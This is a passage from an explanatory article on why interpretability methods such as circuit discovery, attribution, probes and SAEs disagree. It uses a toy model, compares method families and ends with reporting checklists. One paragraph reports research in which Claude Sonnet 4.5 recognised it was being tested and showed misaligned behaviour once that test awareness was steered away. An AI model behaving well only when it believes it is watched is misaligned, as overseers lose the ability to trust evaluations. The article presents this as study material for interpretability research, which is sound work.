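| IBCircuit | Trains a mask to preserve performance with few components | Clean only | 1 |
| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the model | Clean only | 1 |

Ten of the 13 methods belong to the EAP family, so a majority vote would mostly measure agreement within that family. Comparing one method from each family would give a better cross-check. IBCircuit and CD-T are particularly useful because they do not depend on the choice of corrupted prompts, although they could still share errors that come from the clean prompts.

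Seth and colleagues ran six of the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. They compared the 15 highest-scoring components from each method with 15 heads from the published circuit. They also measured each circuit's faithfulness by replacing all activations outside it with corrupted activations and, separately, with zeros.

| Method | Published heads found (of 15) | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
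|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adapts the path along which it averages gradients. The three EAP methods found similar numbers of published heads, but because the methods are related, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than three. CD-T found none of those heads but still produced a faithful circuit. Twelve of its 15 highest-scoring components were MLP blocks, so at most three could be attention heads.

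ACDC's low scores may be due more to the comparison than to the method. ACDC returns a set of edges whose size varies, and CircuitKIT converted it into a fixed number of components. The researchers attribute the poor result to this conversion. They also used only one random seed and did not intend the test to rank the methods in general.

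## What should a researcher conclude when the methods disagree?

A model with only four features, where we know what each one does, shows how two methods can disagree and both be right.

### Four features and five scores

Suppose the score on a task is

m = 2a + 3·min(c, 1) + 5d

where min(c, 1) is the smaller of c and 1. A researcher has four candidate features:

- a is 1 on prompts with the behaviour and 0 on other prompts
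- b always equals a, but the model doesn't read it
- c is 4 on every prompt
- d is 0 on every prompt.

The task score is therefore 5 on prompts with the behaviour and 3 on the others. The first row of the table compares the two kinds of prompt, and the other rows apply to prompts with the behaviour.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
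| Attribution, reference value zero | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in output under zero ablation | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Effect of steering by +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The attribution row gives the predicted drop in output, which is the attribution score with its sign reversed.

Feature c has a gradient of zero because min(c, 1) stays at 1 when c moves slightly away from 4. Setting c to 0 removes the whole term and lowers the output by 3. Feature d contributes nothing while it is 0, but raising it by 1 would add 5 to the output.

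Every number in the table is correct, so the choice of feature depends on what the researcher wants to do:

- To predict the behaviour from activations, either a or b will do.
- To explain why the output is higher on prompts with the behaviour, the answer is a.
- To find what the output of 5 depends on, the answer is a and c.
- To raise the output, a and d both work, and d has the larger effect per unit.

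The reference value matters too. If half the prompts have the behaviour, the mean of a is 0.5 and the mean of c is 4. Mean-ablating a then lowers the output by 1, while mean-ablating c has no effect because c always equals its mean.

Without zero ablation, the researcher could not have distinguished c from a constant feature that the model ignores, since both would score zero in every other row. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. Explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart form an *equivalence class*. If the researcher has only activations, a and b belong to the same class.

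### Patterns of disagreement

Features b, c and d each produce a different conflict between methods. The table lists these and two others.

| Disagreement | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| High activation score, no intervention effect (b) | The feature only accompanies the real cause, or other features can do the same job | Ablate the features that fire alongside it, with and without the feature itself |
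| Low attribution, large ablation effect (c) | The gradient is flat at the original activation, or the methods used different reference values | Use the same reference value for both, then average the gradient along the path to it |
| High attribution, no ablation effect | Other components compensate, or effects on different prompts cancel out | Compare the scores prompt by prompt, then hold the suspected backup components fixed during the ablation |
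| Steering effect, no ablation effect (d) | The feature is inactive on these prompts, or steering pushed it beyond its normal range | Steer within the normal range, and ablate the feature on text where it fires |
| Effect no larger than a random feature's | Any change of that size has this effect, or the test is too small or too crude | Match the size of the random changes, add prompts and measure the specific behaviour |

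Ablating a alone lowers the output by 2, and ablating b as well lowers it no further. If the first term were 2·max(a, b), it would act as an OR gate, and only ablating both a and b would lower the output.

Integrated gradients resolves the conflict for c. The gradient is 3 for the first quarter of the path from 0 to 4 and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.75 and the estimate is 0.75 × 4 = 3, the same as the measured drop. Averaging would not help if the attribution score took its reference value from a prompt without the behaviour, because c is also 4 there and the score would be zero for any number of steps. Patching in that value would also have no effect, so the apparent conflict would come from comparing the attribution score with zero ablation.

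The third pattern appears if we add 4e + 8·max(0.5 − e, 0) to the output, with e equal to 1. The gradient is 4, so attribution predicts a drop of 4 when e is set to zero. But setting e to zero also raises the second term from 0 to 4, so the output doesn't change. Lowering e only to 0.5 reduces the output by 2, and setting e to zero while holding the second term at its original value gives the full drop of 4.

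Testing feature d requires different text. If d fires on other prompts and ablating it there lowers the output, the model does use d, just not on the original prompts. If d never fires on natural text, the steering result shows only how the output responds to an activation value that doesn't normally occur.

The last pattern is the easiest to overinterpret. Suppose ablating a latent lowers the output by 0.3, and ablating random latents lowers it by the same amount on average. This result is no evidence that the first latent has a special role, but if the 95% interval for its reduction runs from −0.5 to 1.1, the result isn't good evidence against a special role either.

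### The order of checks

Many disagreements disappear before anyone needs a new experiment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. They cite a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a four-step protocol for such cases:

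1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same units.
2. Compare their reference values and their definitions of removing a feature.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a more precise run of the same method.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps have not explained it.

Their survey excludes circuits and SAEs, but the protocol carries over to them with a few additions. For features and circuits, a sensible order is:

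1. Match the settings.
2. Name each method's estimand.
3. Estimate the noise by resampling.
4. Compare each result with chance.
5. Run the intervention that the claim is about.

Both methods need the same set-up, including the same reference value if both use one. Otherwise, one researcher may report that component c matters and another that it doesn't, because one replaced its activation with zero and the other with the mean.

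Joshi and colleagues list what the main families of methods estimate. The table shows these estimands next to the question researchers often want to answer.

| Family | Intended question | What the method estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, such as integrated gradients and SHAP | Which inputs are responsible for this output? | The output's local sensitivity to each input, or each input's contribution relative to a chosen reference |
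| Probes | Does the model represent this concept? | Whether a linear boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it |
| Patching and circuit analysis | Which components produce the behaviour? | The effect of replacing particular activations |
| SAEs and other decompositions | What are the model's basic units? | Directions that do well on a training objective, such as accurate reconstruction from few latents |
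| Methods with identifiability guarantees | Which variables can we recover uniquely? | Variables up to an equivalence class, if the method's assumptions hold |

The last family includes *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in some concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method recovers those concepts, though not their order or scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together. Even when the method recovers a concept uniquely, the model may not compute with it, so researchers still need an intervention to test whether it does.

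Two methods from the same family can also disagree because researchers defined their targets too loosely. If a concept occupies several dimensions, probes trained on different datasets can find different directions in the same subspace. Joshi and colleagues regard each direction as valid but incomplete. A researcher can test this by trying each probe on the other probe's dataset and then ablating the subspace that contains both directions. Similarly, if honest answers in a dataset are also more formal, one team may label a latent "honesty" and another may label it "formality". New prompts that vary honesty and formality separately would show which label fits.

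To check whether noise explains the disagreement, a researcher can rerun both methods on bootstrap samples of the prompts. For example, the two methods' top 100 latents might have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.30. If each method's lists have a similarity of only 0.35 across samples, noise could explain most of the disagreement. If the within-method similarity is 0.85, the methods do select different latents. Approximation error needs a separate check, such as the comparison of 200 and 2,000 integrated gradients steps in Sarpong and Commey's example report.

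A result that doesn't beat a suitable statistical baseline could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence against another method's result. The comparison with a baseline comes before the final intervention because it may leave only one finding to test.

**The intervention.** The right test depends on the claim, and Joshi and colleagues suggest what would support several common ones:

- To claim that the model uses a decodable feature, change that feature and measure the output.
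- To claim that a feature matters in general, average its effect over a stated set of prompts and repeat the test with other reference values.
- To claim that a steering direction is the model's own representation of a concept, show that it works on other kinds of prompts, affects little else and combines predictably with other interventions.
- To claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism, test both denoising and noising, and look for other circuits that do equally well.

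Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim, so they treat noising as a practical step towards it, not as proof.

If two methods estimate the same effect, this intervention can show which estimate is more accurate. If they estimate different effects, the researcher can report both. If two circuits pass the same tests, the evidence doesn't justify choosing between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which changes to the task would narrow the equivalence class, which here is the set of circuits that pass the same tests. For a and b, adding prompts on which they differ would be enough.

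Sarpong and Commey also argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their reference values and other choices, and that otherwise it reflects those choices. This is good advice for a researcher who doesn't know how the methods differ, but it is too strong as a general rule. The gradient and zero ablation disagree about c because the output is flat near 4 and falls below 1. The researcher learns this fact about the model by comparing two methods that make different choices.

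### The pragmatic view

A researcher with a practical goal may not need to reconcile the methods. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for judging methods by how well they do on a *proxy task*, a measurable task that tracks progress towards the real goal. The company's interpretability team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, and adding complexity only if those fail.

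The team came to this view partly through its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but could not say how a smaller error affected an SAE's usefulness. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had expected probes on SAE latents to generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. SAEs were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

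Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. On the pragmatic view, this comparison is enough to choose the vector, even if another method would have ranked different features first.

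In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that researchers should evaluate interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field, though they also see a place for exploratory work.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Suppose a monitor in the toy model raises an alarm whenever b is 1. It works perfectly on every prompt in the original data, because b equals a there. If new prompts activate b without a, it will raise false alarms, and researchers couldn't predict this from its earlier performance.

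Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority partly because SAE probes generalised poorly. Joshi and colleagues attribute the poor generalisation to training data that did not determine which features should generalise, and see it as a reason to constrain and evaluate SAEs better.

The difference is smaller in practice. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and advises researchers to test on different data. It also acknowledges that when steering changes a model's behaviour, it is hard to verify that the change comes from reduced test awareness and not from a side effect. Deciding between those explanations requires knowing what the steering experiment measured. Joshi and colleagues, meanwhile, leave open whether the assumptions behind identifiability guarantees hold for deployed models.

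Researchers can use task performance to choose between methods when the test data resemble the data the chosen method will be used on. Task performance is a weaker guide for prompts that nobody can test in advance. In either case, it is worth stating the estimand (the quantity being estimated), which takes one sentence. Proving that the evidence identifies a unique explanation is much harder and may be unnecessary for a narrow task.

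### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, and Joshi and colleagues propose a seven-item one for claims about a model's internals. Combined and adapted to features and circuits, they suggest that a paper should state:

- the model, the SAE and the prompts
- the output measure and the token positions
- the units, and whether the scores are signed or absolute
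- the reference value or steering strength, and the number of steps for methods that average gradients
- the estimand
- the number of candidates and prompts, the random seeds and the uncertainty
- the statistical baselines, including results with randomised weights or shuffled labels
- the explanations that the tests did not rule out
- the models, tasks and kinds of prompt to which the claim applies.

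Verbs such as "encodes" don't specify the estimand clearly. Joshi and colleagues treat "X encodes Y" as an associational claim in their checklist, but as a claim on the highest rung of the causal ladder in their pilot study. When seven language models classified the study's claims using the same instructions, the share they marked as stronger than the evidence ranged from 34% to 66%.

The researcher can avoid this ambiguity by describing the measurement rather than writing that c "controls" the output. For example, they could write that setting c to zero lowered the output from 5 to 2 on prompts with the behaviour, while replacing c with its mean left the output unchanged.

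It also helps to publish every candidate's score and how often it fired. A list of the top 100 latents lets others calculate overlap only up to that cutoff. With the full data, they can try larger cutoffs, compare whole rankings and work out how much overlap to expect by chance among the latents that were active.
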